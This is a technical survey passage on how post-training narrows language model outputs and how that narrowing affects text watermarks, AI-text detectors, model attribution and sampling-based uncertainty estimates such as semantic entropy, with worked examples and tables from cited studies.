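*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tests the red-green list watermark on LLaMA, a base model, and on Vicuna, which is LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning on instructions. Across texts ranging from news and encyclopedia articles to patents and computer code, Vicuna's watermark was generally weaker, although the two models scored about the same on legal, medical and patent texts. For a separate test, the researchers had to raise the boost $\delta$ to 4 to make Vicuna's watermark strong enough. That multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 55, compared with about 7 for a boost of 2.

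This supports the worry only for SFT, because Vicuna had no preference training. The texts were also documents rather than requests to an assistant. If post-training mostly changes how a model writes its own replies, the loss could be larger in a chat.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports a larger gap, though its comparison is looser. It defines a text's watermark potential as one minus the average probability the model gave to the tokens it generated. For a single token, the expected value is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, the chance that two draws differ. This chance also determines the strength of a one-round tournament. The average potential was 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the paper's bound for one of its schemes, the evidence grows with the text's length times the square of the potential, so Alpaca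 would need about 4.4 times as much text as LLaMA for the same evidence.

Detection became nearly certain once the potential multiplied by the number of tokens passed about 60. That takes 102 tokens at LLaMA's average potential and 214 at Alpaca's. Alpaca's replies were limited to 200 tokens, and only about a quarter of them were detectable. Some of the gap between the models comes from the prompts, because LLaMA was continuing news articles while Alpaca was answering users' instructions.

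No comparable test seems to exist for RLHF or DPO. The claim that they weaken watermarks is inferred from two well-supported findings, that preference training lowers entropy and that watermarks weaken as entropy falls. It would be surprising if the claim were false, but the size of the effect on a particular chatbot is still mostly guesswork.

Post-trained models also differ a great deal among themselves. *WaterMax* (2024) tested the red-green list and the Gumbel scheme on three of them at a false positive rate of one in a million. Both schemes nearly failed on Llama 2 7B Chat and worked well on the smaller Phi-3-mini, with Llama 3 8B in between. The models' measured entropies fell in the same order. (The Gumbel scheme needed only 93 tokens on Llama 2 Chat in the earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues, but with a false positive rate of 2%. One in a million takes roughly five times as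 many.)

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, had instruction-tuned models from four families rewrite passages of Dickens with a watermark. The Gemma 3 models had too little entropy to produce a strong watermark at any model size. In the other families, only the smaller models could produce one. Rewriting leaves a model less freedom than writing from scratch, so these results probably understate how strongly the models could watermark original text, but the families can still be compared because they all had the same task.

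### Watermarks compared with other detectors

Bahri and Wieting measured how well watermarks work on post-trained models, and whether other detectors can help where watermarks fall short. They watermarked Gemma-7B-instruct and used Mistral-7B-instruct as the rival model, then swapped the two. The prompts were 5,233 requests for ideas, written pieces, general answers and summaries, plus 4,855 questions asking for simple explanations. Both models sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. A detector had to separate the watermarked model's replies from an equal number of human replies to the same prompts, so guessing would be right half the time.

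The simplest detector that doesn't need a watermark computes the average log probability that a language model assigns to the text. People choose unlikely words more often than models do, so a high average suggests that a model wrote the text. The detector computes this score without the prompt, which it normally doesn't have. Bahri and Wieting point out that the correct probability would be an average over all the prompts that might have produced the text.

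Binoculars, another detector, adjusts for the fact that some texts are surprising whoever writes them. It divides the text's surprise under one model by the typical surprise of that model's predictions under a second model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The usual pair is Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. A third approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Bahri and Wieting fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on unwatermarked replies from the model they wanted to detect and on replies by people and the rival model.

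When Gemma's replies to the first set of prompts were cut to 100 tokens, the Gumbel watermark detector was correct 90.4% of the time. Average log probability (91.7%) and Binoculars (93.1%), which don't use the watermark key, did slightly better. The table shows results for the other schemes and for a logistic regression that combined each watermark's score with the classifier's.

| Watermark | Watermark alone | Classifier alone | Both |
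|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Red-green list, $\delta=0.5$ | 58.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| Red-green list, $\delta=2$ | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Red-green list, $\delta=3$ | 90.2% | 82.2% | 98.2% |
| Bahri and Wieting's scheme | 89.9% | 85.2% | 98.6% |
| Fixed sequence of random numbers | 61.0% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The last row is a version of the scheme from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, which doesn't use the preceding tokens as a seed.

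Combining the watermark with the classifier does improve detection, but the watermark can't account for all of the gain. Alone, the weakest red-green list was only 8 points more accurate than guessing, and the classifier was 36 points more accurate. If the two signals are independent and each detector already makes the best use of its own, their advantages can at most add up, which would give 94% accuracy. The combination reached 96.2%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier's threshold, which Bahri and Wieting set on the other collection of prompts, didn't suit this one, and that the regression partly corrected it. The difference between the weakest and strongest red-green lists is a fairer measure of the watermark's contribution. With the strongest list, the combination's error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.8%, even though the stronger mark distorted the text and made the classifier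 less accurate.

Watermarks also have an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure, which is that their false positive rate doesn't depend on the writer's style as a detector like Binoculars' presumably does. Unmarked text has no connection with the watermark's key, whatever its style. If Binoculars' errors were split evenly between human and machine text, it would wrongly flag about 69 of every 1,000 human texts, and presumably more for someone with a plain, predictable style. That is far too many for a school that punishes students based on the result. For each watermarking scheme, Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 candidate keys, kept the one whose scores on unmarked text best fitted the theory, and checked the resulting error rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

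Bahri and Wieting tested the effect of entropy by sorting prompts into fifths. For each prompt, they used four unwatermarked replies to estimate the entropy of the first 100 tokens. Watermark detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-entropy fifth than on the highest, while the classifier did almost equally well on all five. On the lowest fifth, adding the classifier to a watermark raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%.

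Paraphrasing the text removes most of this benefit. After Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrased the replies, the watermark detectors did little better than guessing, and the other detectors fell to between 70% and 80%. Replacing random words weakened the watermarks but defeated the detectors based on probability, because a single absurd word can make a whole text look improbable.

The study can't show how much post-training contributed to these results, because it compared easy and hard prompts for the same two assistants and included no base models. Bahri and Wieting also prevented the models from ending a reply before 250 tokens. A model asked where Mount Whitney is had to keep writing after it had answered, so the experiment left out the short answers that are hardest to watermark. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* includes some short answers. On a thousand trivia questions,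 watermarked answers from two chat models scored on average between 0.5 and 1.3 standard deviations above chance, well below the usual threshold of 4.

### Why narrowing can help a detector without a key

The formula for the optimum of preference training shows what such a detector can look for. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

The left side is the log ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test distinguishes two known distributions better than one based on this ratio. For a given prompt, $\log Z$ is constant, so the reward is the best possible score for telling the trained model's responses from the reference model's. If the reference model writes roughly as people do, the reward also helps tell the trained model's responses from human writing.

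In the earlier example of a model evenly split between answers A and B, preference training lowers the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.12, so a distortion-free watermark loses 0.88 bits of possible evidence. The average log ratio, which is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, rises from zero to 0.88 bits. If people also split evenly between A and B, a detector without a key therefore gains an average of 0.88 bits of evidence, the same amount the watermark loses.

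The two amounts match because the reference model was evenly split, and in general they will differ. A real detector must also approximate both distributions. But the example shows how the same training can hurt one kind of detector and help another.

*ReMoDetect* (2024) turns reward models into detectors. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, where 50% is guessing. On GPT-4 text in the style of biomedical papers, its main version scored 96.1%. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of alternatives a model might have written, scored 85.0%. On news, the scores were 98.8% and 90.7%. None of the reward models it started from came from OpenAI, so the preferences that shape different companies' models must overlap a good deal. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the margins may differ for current ones.

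Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested one model at three stages of training. The table gives the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and of GPTZero, a commercial detector.

| Task and detector | Llama-7B base | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
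| Answering questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The first two rows fit the theory, but the replies also became much longer at each stage, and both detectors work better on long texts. The human texts for that task answered biomedical questions, while the model responded to general instructions, so the detectors may partly have picked up the difference in subject. On the second task, which mixes prose with code from Stack Exchange, RLHF made the text harder for Fast-DetectGPT to recognise. With only 100 texts of each kind, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

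Newer commercial detectors show the expected pattern more clearly. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two of them classified text from base models as human far more often than text from instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

Low entropy helps these detectors only if people would have written something less predictable. In Bahri and Wieting's experiment, average log probability and the watermarks both worked worse on low-entropy prompts. Alignment training narrows only the model's replies, whereas a prompt with one natural answer also narrows the human replies, leaving less difference to detect.

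### Code and mathematics

Code has low entropy even when a base model writes it. After "import numpy as", the next token is almost certain to be "np", because programmers nearly always use that abbreviation. People and models are therefore predictable in the same places, so detectors without a watermark key have little evidence for telling their code apart.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, compared both kinds of detector on StarCoder, a model trained on code. On two sets of Python problems, six detectors without a watermark had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.57, which is roughly chance. The red-green list reached 0.90 and 0.93, but it caught only 65% and 72% of the marked programs at a false positive rate of 5%. It also lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, from 33% to 25% on one set and from 38% to 24% on the other.

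So for code the watermark is the better detector, although low entropy weakens it. In *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculated how weak it could get for 200-token texts with an average spike entropy of 0.61. On this measure, a fully predictable token scores 0.57, and the news texts in the original red-green experiment averaged 0.81. At a false positive rate of 2.3%, the ordinary detector would miss 84% of the low-entropy texts. Giving low-entropy tokens less weight reduces this to 33%. The calculation assumes the lowest share of green tokens that the theory allows, so real miss rates should be lower.

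Discounting low-entropy tokens also throws away some of the best evidence. Suppose the model gave red tokens 95% of the probability, but the text has a green one. That would be rare without a watermark, yet a detector that weights tokens by entropy gives it little weight. *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes’ Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) scores each token by how much more probable the watermark made it. With a boost of 2, the unexpected green token scores 1.72. A green token where green already had 95% of the probability scores only 0.04, although the ordinary detector counts the two equally. On school mathematics problems, with a false positive rate of 1%, this score raised detection from below 60% to over 90%. The detector needs a language model to estimate the probabilities, but that model can be smaller than the original.

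Larger models seem to leave even less room for a watermark in code. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models rewrite short Python programs with the Gumbel watermark. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the detector caught none of the 70-billion-parameter model's programs, even at a temperature of 1.4. At that temperature, it caught 29% of the 8-billion-parameter model's working programs, but only 71% of that model's programs still worked. All these models were instruction-tuned, so the difference must come from size or something that goes with it, not from whether a model was post-trained.

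*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, after tuning each watermark's settings on the same data. The watermarks tended to perform inconsistently across the entropy levels. The loss of text quality needed to make a watermark detectable varied with the task and the entropy. Ordinary handling of the text, not intended to remove the watermark, also weakened it substantially.

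### Which model wrote it

A company may want to know whether a text came from its own model or a competitor's. A detector trained only to separate human from machine writing can't help, since both models' texts are machine-written. Bahri and Wieting repeated their tests with the rival model's replies in place of the human ones and found much the same pattern. Combining the Gumbel watermark with average log probability improved accuracy by 5.2 points, and combining the watermark with the classifier improved it by 1.9. The classifier was trained on examples from both models, so it could learn the differences between them.

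Whether narrowing makes models easier to tell apart depends on where each one ends up. If two models are equally likely to have written a text, and give response $y$ with probabilities $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$, the best possible accuracy from the text alone is

$$1-\tfrac12\sum_y\min\bigl(P(y),Q(y)\bigr).$$

The sum is the overlap between the models. The table applies this to some extreme cases, with a watermark false positive rate of one in a thousand.

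| Replies to one prompt | Best accuracy from text alone | Distortion-free watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Both models always give the same reply | 50% | Practically useless |
| Each always gives its own, different reply | 100% | Practically useless |
| Both choose evenly among the same million replies | 50% | Can catch every marked reply |

Real models show signs of the first two cases. The two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, so no detector could tell them apart from that reply. But on d'Aliberti and colleagues' problems, different models tended to settle on different solutions, so a graph colouring could indicate which model produced it.

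Most replies are in between, because two models can share an idea and word it differently. Jiang and colleagues' similarity scores give little indication of whether a classifier can tell the models apart, because it can use small habits of wording. As models converge in wording too, a watermark becomes more useful than a classifier for attribution, provided each company has its own key and the replies still vary.

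### When the model reasons before answering

Reasoning models create a further problem for watermarks, because much of the randomness may go into text that the detector never sees. If $R$ is the hidden reasoning and $A$ the visible answer, the answer's entropy has two parts:

$$H(A)=H(A\mid R)+I(A;R).$$

The second term, the mutual information, is the part of the answer's variety that the reasoning has already determined. A watermark on the answer's tokens can use only the first term, the variety that remains.

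Suppose a user asks for the name of a lighthouse keeper, and the model lists sixteen names in its reasoning and picks one at random. Across many conversations, the answer has 4 bits of entropy. But the name is already fixed when the model writes the answer, so the watermark has no choice to influence at that point. An auditor who measured variety by asking the question repeatedly would overestimate how much entropy the watermark can use.

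A company could mark the reasoning instead, but an outsider who receives only the answer couldn't check that mark. The company could check it if it stored the reasoning, but it could then also search its records for the reply. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) puts its signal into the reasoning and detects it from the token probabilities that the model returns. The method doesn't cover services that hide the reasoning completely or return only text. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) marks only the answer, because a red-green list can disrupt the logic of the reasoning and make the answer worse. It adjusts the strength of the mark for each candidate word according to how well the word fits the preceding reasoning.

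The size of the second term for ordinary requests is an open question. A model that plans only the content of its answer still has many choices of wording to make in a long explanation, whereas one that drafts the whole reply in its reasoning and then copies it out has almost none left. Yang and colleagues found low branching factors in reasoning models, but an average over the whole output doesn't show how the entropy divides between the reasoning and the answer.

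### Watermarks in use and the European rules

As of late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all watermark text from their main models. Google and Anthropic use versions of tournament sampling. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) tested such schemes on a small instruction-tuned Llama model and found that weaker rounds preserved more entropy and left later rounds with a stronger signal.

These watermarks cover text from the companies' own services. Someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A detector that doesn't need a key may be the only option for unwatermarked text.

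Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, as well as images, audio and video, in a form that machines can read and detect. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The marks must be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, and the Act allows for the limitations of different types of content. The code of practice's exclusion of texts under 200 tokens is consistent with these allowances.

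For the average 200-token text to reach the cut-off of four standard deviations above chance, the excess score per token must be about 0.28. By the earlier formula for the Gumbel scheme, that takes 0.28 to 0.44 nats of entropy per token, or a branching factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.6. The models that kept a branching factor of 2.17 on stories after preference training would need only 27 to 65 tokens to reach the cut-off. Llama 3's aligned 70-billion-parameter model had a branching factor of 1.28 on exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, and would need roughly 260 to 640 tokens.

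A minimum length is therefore a poor guide to which texts can hold a watermark. The code excludes a 100-token story that may have a clear mark, but accepts a 300-token program or worked solution that may have no detectable mark.

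## Estimating a model's uncertainty by asking it several times

A watermark weakens whenever a model has fewer ways to write a reply. An uncertainty score based on repeated answers is less vulnerable to this narrowing, because it only requires answers to vary on questions the model is likely to get wrong. The score loses its value if post-training makes the model repeat its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

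### Three ways of comparing answers

Semantic entropy groups several answers to one question by meaning. In the usual version, a second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and counts them as the same if both do. These judgements can conflict, since one answer may match a second and the second a third when the first and third don't match. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, follow a simple rule for such cases. They go through the answers in order, and each answer joins the first group whose first member it matches or else starts a new group. If group $m$ has a share $p_m$ of the answers, the score is

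$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_m p_m\log p_m.$$

Self-consistency uses the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. SelfCheckGPT treats one answer as the main one and checks whether the other samples support its claims (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The comparison can use embedding similarity, a model that detects contradictions, or word overlap (*BEACON*, 2026). Because SelfCheckGPT scores claims rather than questions, it can flag one sentence in a long answer.

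Suppose we ask a model ten times what year Mount Whitney was first climbed, and it answers 1873 six times, 1864 three times and 1871 once. The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, compared with 2.30 if all ten answers differed. Self-consistency is 0.6, and its negative logarithm, 0.51 nats, estimates the meaning-level min-entropy. The SelfCheckGPT result depends on which answer is the main one, because four of the other nine samples contradict 1873 but all nine contradict 1871.

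If all ten answers are 1873, the semantic entropy is zero, self-consistency is 1 and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction. All three scores would be the same if all ten answers were 1871.

Ten matching answers are also weaker evidence of certainty than they look. A model that gives its most likely answer only 74% of the time will still give it ten times in a row about once in twenty attempts. Self-consistency tends to overstate agreement too, because it uses the same sample to pick the most common answer and to measure its share. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one in ten draws has an average share of 62%, not 50%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyse this bias in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* and correct it by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another.

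### Two kinds of failure

An uncertainty score can fail when it stops ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score that ranks answers well can still be badly calibrated, meaning that the confidence doesn't match the share of answers that are right. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

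Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and repeats the same answer 95% of the time on each question it gets right and 85% of the time on each one it gets wrong. Agreement is always higher on the right answers, so the AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 91%, so the model is badly overconfident. A developer with some labelled questions can correct the overconfidence by measuring how often answers at each level of agreement are right. If the model instead gave the same answer every time to every question, the AUROC would be 0.5. The developer could still relabel every answer as 60% certain, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

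Overconfidence is therefore the milder failure, provided someone has labelled questions like the ones users will ask. No rescaling can restore a lost ranking.

### Calibration before and after preference training

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of calibration, with over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two collections of factual questions. Each prompt included five solved examples, all written as short phrases, full sentences or step-by-step reasoning, to show the desired style. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, reduced each to a short answer and merged the equivalent ones. They measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer.

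Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were less accurate. Many of the instruct models, which had been through post-training, were miscalibrated and typically overconfident.

To find which training stage causes miscalibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the SFT model's calibration stayed much closer to the base model's. The comparison covers only one lineage, but the result matches their theory's prediction.

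van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, found a similar effect with RLHF and a different kind of confidence, which they computed from the token probabilities of a single answer. On school mathematics problems, further RLHF raised the calibration error of a small Gemma 2 model from 12% to 18%, and that of a Qwen 2.5 model from 43% to 51%. Accuracy also fell, by three and seven points, so some of the extra error came from worse answers rather than higher confidence. Both models had already been through some post-training, so these figures don't measure the distance from a base model.

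### Why next-token training calibrates answers

It isn't obvious why training a model only to predict tokens should make its confidence match how often its answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration by arguing that a miscalibrated model could easily have become better at predicting tokens.

Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer with probability $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them on which that answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale the rest. The average log probability of the correct answer changes by

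$$\Delta(\tau)=a\tau-\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\bigr).$$

At $\tau=0$ the slope is $a-c$, so a small adjustment in one direction improves the model's predictions unless confidence equals accuracy. If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 60% and gains 0.023 nats per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type reduces its loss. They then assume that training finds all the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible but informal, as they acknowledge.

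The model must also be able to make the adjustment. A language model can reduce the probability of the answer "Paris" only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. To do this, it must predict how likely each opening is to lead to "Paris". The argument therefore applies only to questions for which the model can predict its distribution of answers before it starts writing.

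That condition fails when a model reasons step by step. The reasoning is meant to reach an answer that the model couldn't have given at once, so the model can't predict how often it will reach each answer. In the mathematics tests, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. For example, if 20 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 30 scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 40%. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the easier set of problems and overconfident on the harder one.

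Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's final answers would be distributed. The models whose add-ons predicted poorly also had larger calibration errors. These were the models that reasoned step by step, and the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

SFT minimises the same loss as base training, so the argument for calibration extends to it, but only relative to the training examples. A model that learns from another model's answers, as the Think line of Olmo 3 did, becomes calibrated to what that model would say, which may be wrong. Preference training rewards the preferred answer, and the reward is the same whether the model gives that answer 60% or 98% of the time.

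The formula for the optimum of preference training shows how this overconfidence can make it hard to rank questions by uncertainty. Suppose three questions have two possible answers each, and the answers raters prefer get 55%, 60% and 70% of their votes. Suppose also that answers with those vote shares are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives the preferred answers probabilities of 88%, 98.3% and 99.98%. These are all far too high, but they are still in the right order, so someone who knew the exact probabilities could correct them. Ten samples per question often aren't enough to recover that order. All ten agree 28%, 84% and 99.8% of the time, so the second and third questions usually get the same uncertainty score of zero.

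### When all ten answers agree

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled an aligned model ten times at temperature 1 on each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions about popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster. On the first 200 questions, Liu also compared models at different stages of training. The table shows the share of questions with a single cluster.

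| Models | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not released | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr (DPO) | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 (DPO, then RLVR) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

The effect in Qwen is large, but preference training does not always make a model's sampled answers all agree. In the Tulu 3 line, the answers formed a single cluster on only one question in 200, and the average number of clusters rose slightly between SFT and the final model. The single-cluster rate for Mistral's own instruct model was 1%.

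The evidence only weakly supports Liu's claim that DPO is the main cause. In the Zephyr line, the rise from 1.5% to 4% is an increase from three questions to eight. The average number of clusters fell from 9.28 to 8.63 during SFT and to 8.01 during DPO, so both stages reduced it by about the same amount. Qwen3-14B showed by far the largest effect, but no SFT version of it is public.

Liu also argues that training leaves much more entropy in the tokens than in the answers, but the figures for the Zephyr line don't establish that the answers lost their variety while the tokens kept theirs. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, a loss of 34%. The entropy of the answer clusters fell from 2.170 to 1.897 nats, a loss of only 13%. The 13% may be an underestimate, because the entropy of ten samples can't exceed 2.30 nats and the base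 model was already near that ceiling.

The rate of 40% depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Liu's main method merges answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, so it measures similarity of wording. Using embeddings instead raised the rate to 79%. With models that test whether each answer implies the other, as in standard semantic entropy, only 6% to 9% of the first 200 questions had a single cluster, compared with 28.5% by the letter method. Two embedding models both gave high rates on a set of 50 questions, but their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This suggests that at least one of them wasn't measuring which questions the model answers uniformly, although Liu takes the result as independent confirmation.

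Answer length also matters, but Liu's results on it are hard to reconcile. Most answers had a 40-token limit. When Liu raised the limit to 200 for Qwen3-14B, the rate measured by the letter method fell from 32% to 8% on 50 questions. A test of Mistral's instruct model with embeddings gave 33.5% at 200 tokens, but it used a different model, method and number of questions. All the models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran in compressed 4-bit form, and a single researcher did all the work.

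On the questions with one cluster, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because by definition it gives all of them a score of zero and so can't rank them. On the questions where the answers varied, it still reached only 0.572. Uniform answers therefore can't be the main reason the method did so badly on TruthfulQA.

The dataset, TruthfulQA, is probably a larger part of the problem, because its questions target popular misconceptions, which models learn from people's writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, with wrong answers only slightly more varied than right ones. Nakkiran and colleagues excluded this kind of dataset from their theory, since even a base model has no reason to be calibrated on questions selected for common errors.

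On more ordinary questions, post-trained models do much better. Yu and colleagues applied semantic entropy to instruct versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.84 on trivia questions, and each model averaged between 0.74 and 0.79 over four datasets. Other benchmarks are harder, and *BEACON* reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for its best version of SelfCheckGPT. The trivia results show that post-training hasn't generally destroyed semantic entropy's ability to rank wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones. But none of these studies measured AUROC for a base model and its preference-trained version on the same questions, so the effect of preference training on this ability remains unknown.

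### Agreement on the right answer

Agreement between a model's answers does no harm on a question it gets right, but across many questions, post-training can raise accuracy and still increase the number of errors that go unnoticed. Suppose a check flags any question on which a model's answers vary. A base model answers 100 questions. It gives the same answer every time on 40 of them and gets 38 of those right. On the other 60 its answers vary, and the most common one is right 30 times. After training, the model gives the same answer every time on 90 questions and gets 80 of those right, along with three of the remaining ten. Accuracy has risen from 68% to 83%, but the number of unflagged wrong answers has grown from two to ten, and the error rate among unflagged answers has risen from 5% to 11%. The user gets far more correct answers without a warning, but also more wrong ones, so whether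 the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnoticed error does.

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, rewarding it only for correct answers. On new HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 19% to 31%, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 to 0.81. On NQ-Open, a set of ordinary search questions that the training hadn't covered, accuracy stayed at 45%, but the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and the calibration error rose from 12% to 17%. The extra agreement among sampled answers improved the uncertainty estimates where the model had learned something and slightly worsened them where it hadn't. But on a third dataset the AUROC rose although accuracy didn't, and the Qwen and Mistral models changed little.

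### Signals from a single answer

If repeated answers stop varying, the probabilities behind one answer may still be informative. Average token entropy is the simplest such signal. On TruthfulQA, Liu found an AUROC of 0.599 for token entropy and 0.548 for semantic entropy, and token entropy did equally well on questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster. Token entropy's score is only slightly better than guessing, which would give 0.5, and in half of the dataset's categories it tended to rank right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, token entropy reached 0.724, but response length alone reached 0.849.

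Token entropy also often measures the wrong thing. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) points out that it measures uncertainty about the next token rather than the whole response. In a long solution, a model may be unsure at only a few tokens, which barely raises the average entropy even if those tokens decide between incompatible answers. The paper instead estimates a Rényi entropy over whole responses, for decoding methods that already develop several candidate responses in parallel, so no extra responses are needed.

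In long answers, token entropy and semantic entropy both weaken as signals after the first mistake. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied Qwen3 models as they wrote long factual texts. Token entropy spiked when a model began an unsupported claim, but the spike fell to half its height within one token. Once a biography gives someone the wrong birthplace, the false details that follow from it can be quite predictable. Within a run of fabrications, semantic entropy was about 28% to 34% lower on the later ones than on the first, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. The study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes this worse.

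Uncertainty can also be measured by the probability of the most likely answer, on which min-entropy depends. Self-consistency estimates this probability by counting matching samples, so it can't distinguish between questions on which all ten samples agree. A developer who can read the probability directly can still tell 98.3% from 99.98%, and can therefore rank questions that sampling leaves tied. The probability still measures agreement rather than truth, and Wang and colleagues note that it can be 1 for a model that is wrong every time. Outsiders can't use it or token entropy with models that don't return probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

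Developers can also estimate uncertainty with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) both describe semantic entropy probes, which predict semantic entropy from a single pass and avoid a five- to tenfold increase in computation. But a probe that learns to imitate semantic entropy also learns to give a low score to errors that the model always repeats. Probes trained on answers labelled right or wrong don't have this limitation. In *The Confidence Manifold*, these probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. However, they need labels and access to the model's weights, and a probe that works on popular misconceptions may not work on other errors.

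### Asking reasoning models how sure they are

Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with self-consistency on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the average AUROC.

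| Signal | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement did worse than stated confidence at every sample size. With two samples, agreement can take only two values, which partly explains why it did poorly there. But with the number of generated tokens held constant, agreement was also markedly weaker when one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. A long chain of reasoning may contain several rejected answers before the final one, so the disagreement occurs within a sample rather than between samples. Agreement was still the better signal on law questions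 and on hard competition problems, where its AUROC from two samples was 0.83, against 0.67 for stated confidence.

Even so, agreement added a good deal of information. With two samples, the average of the two signals beat either signal alone with eight. Using fewer samples saves compute, because a reasoning model has to generate a whole new chain of reasoning for each one.

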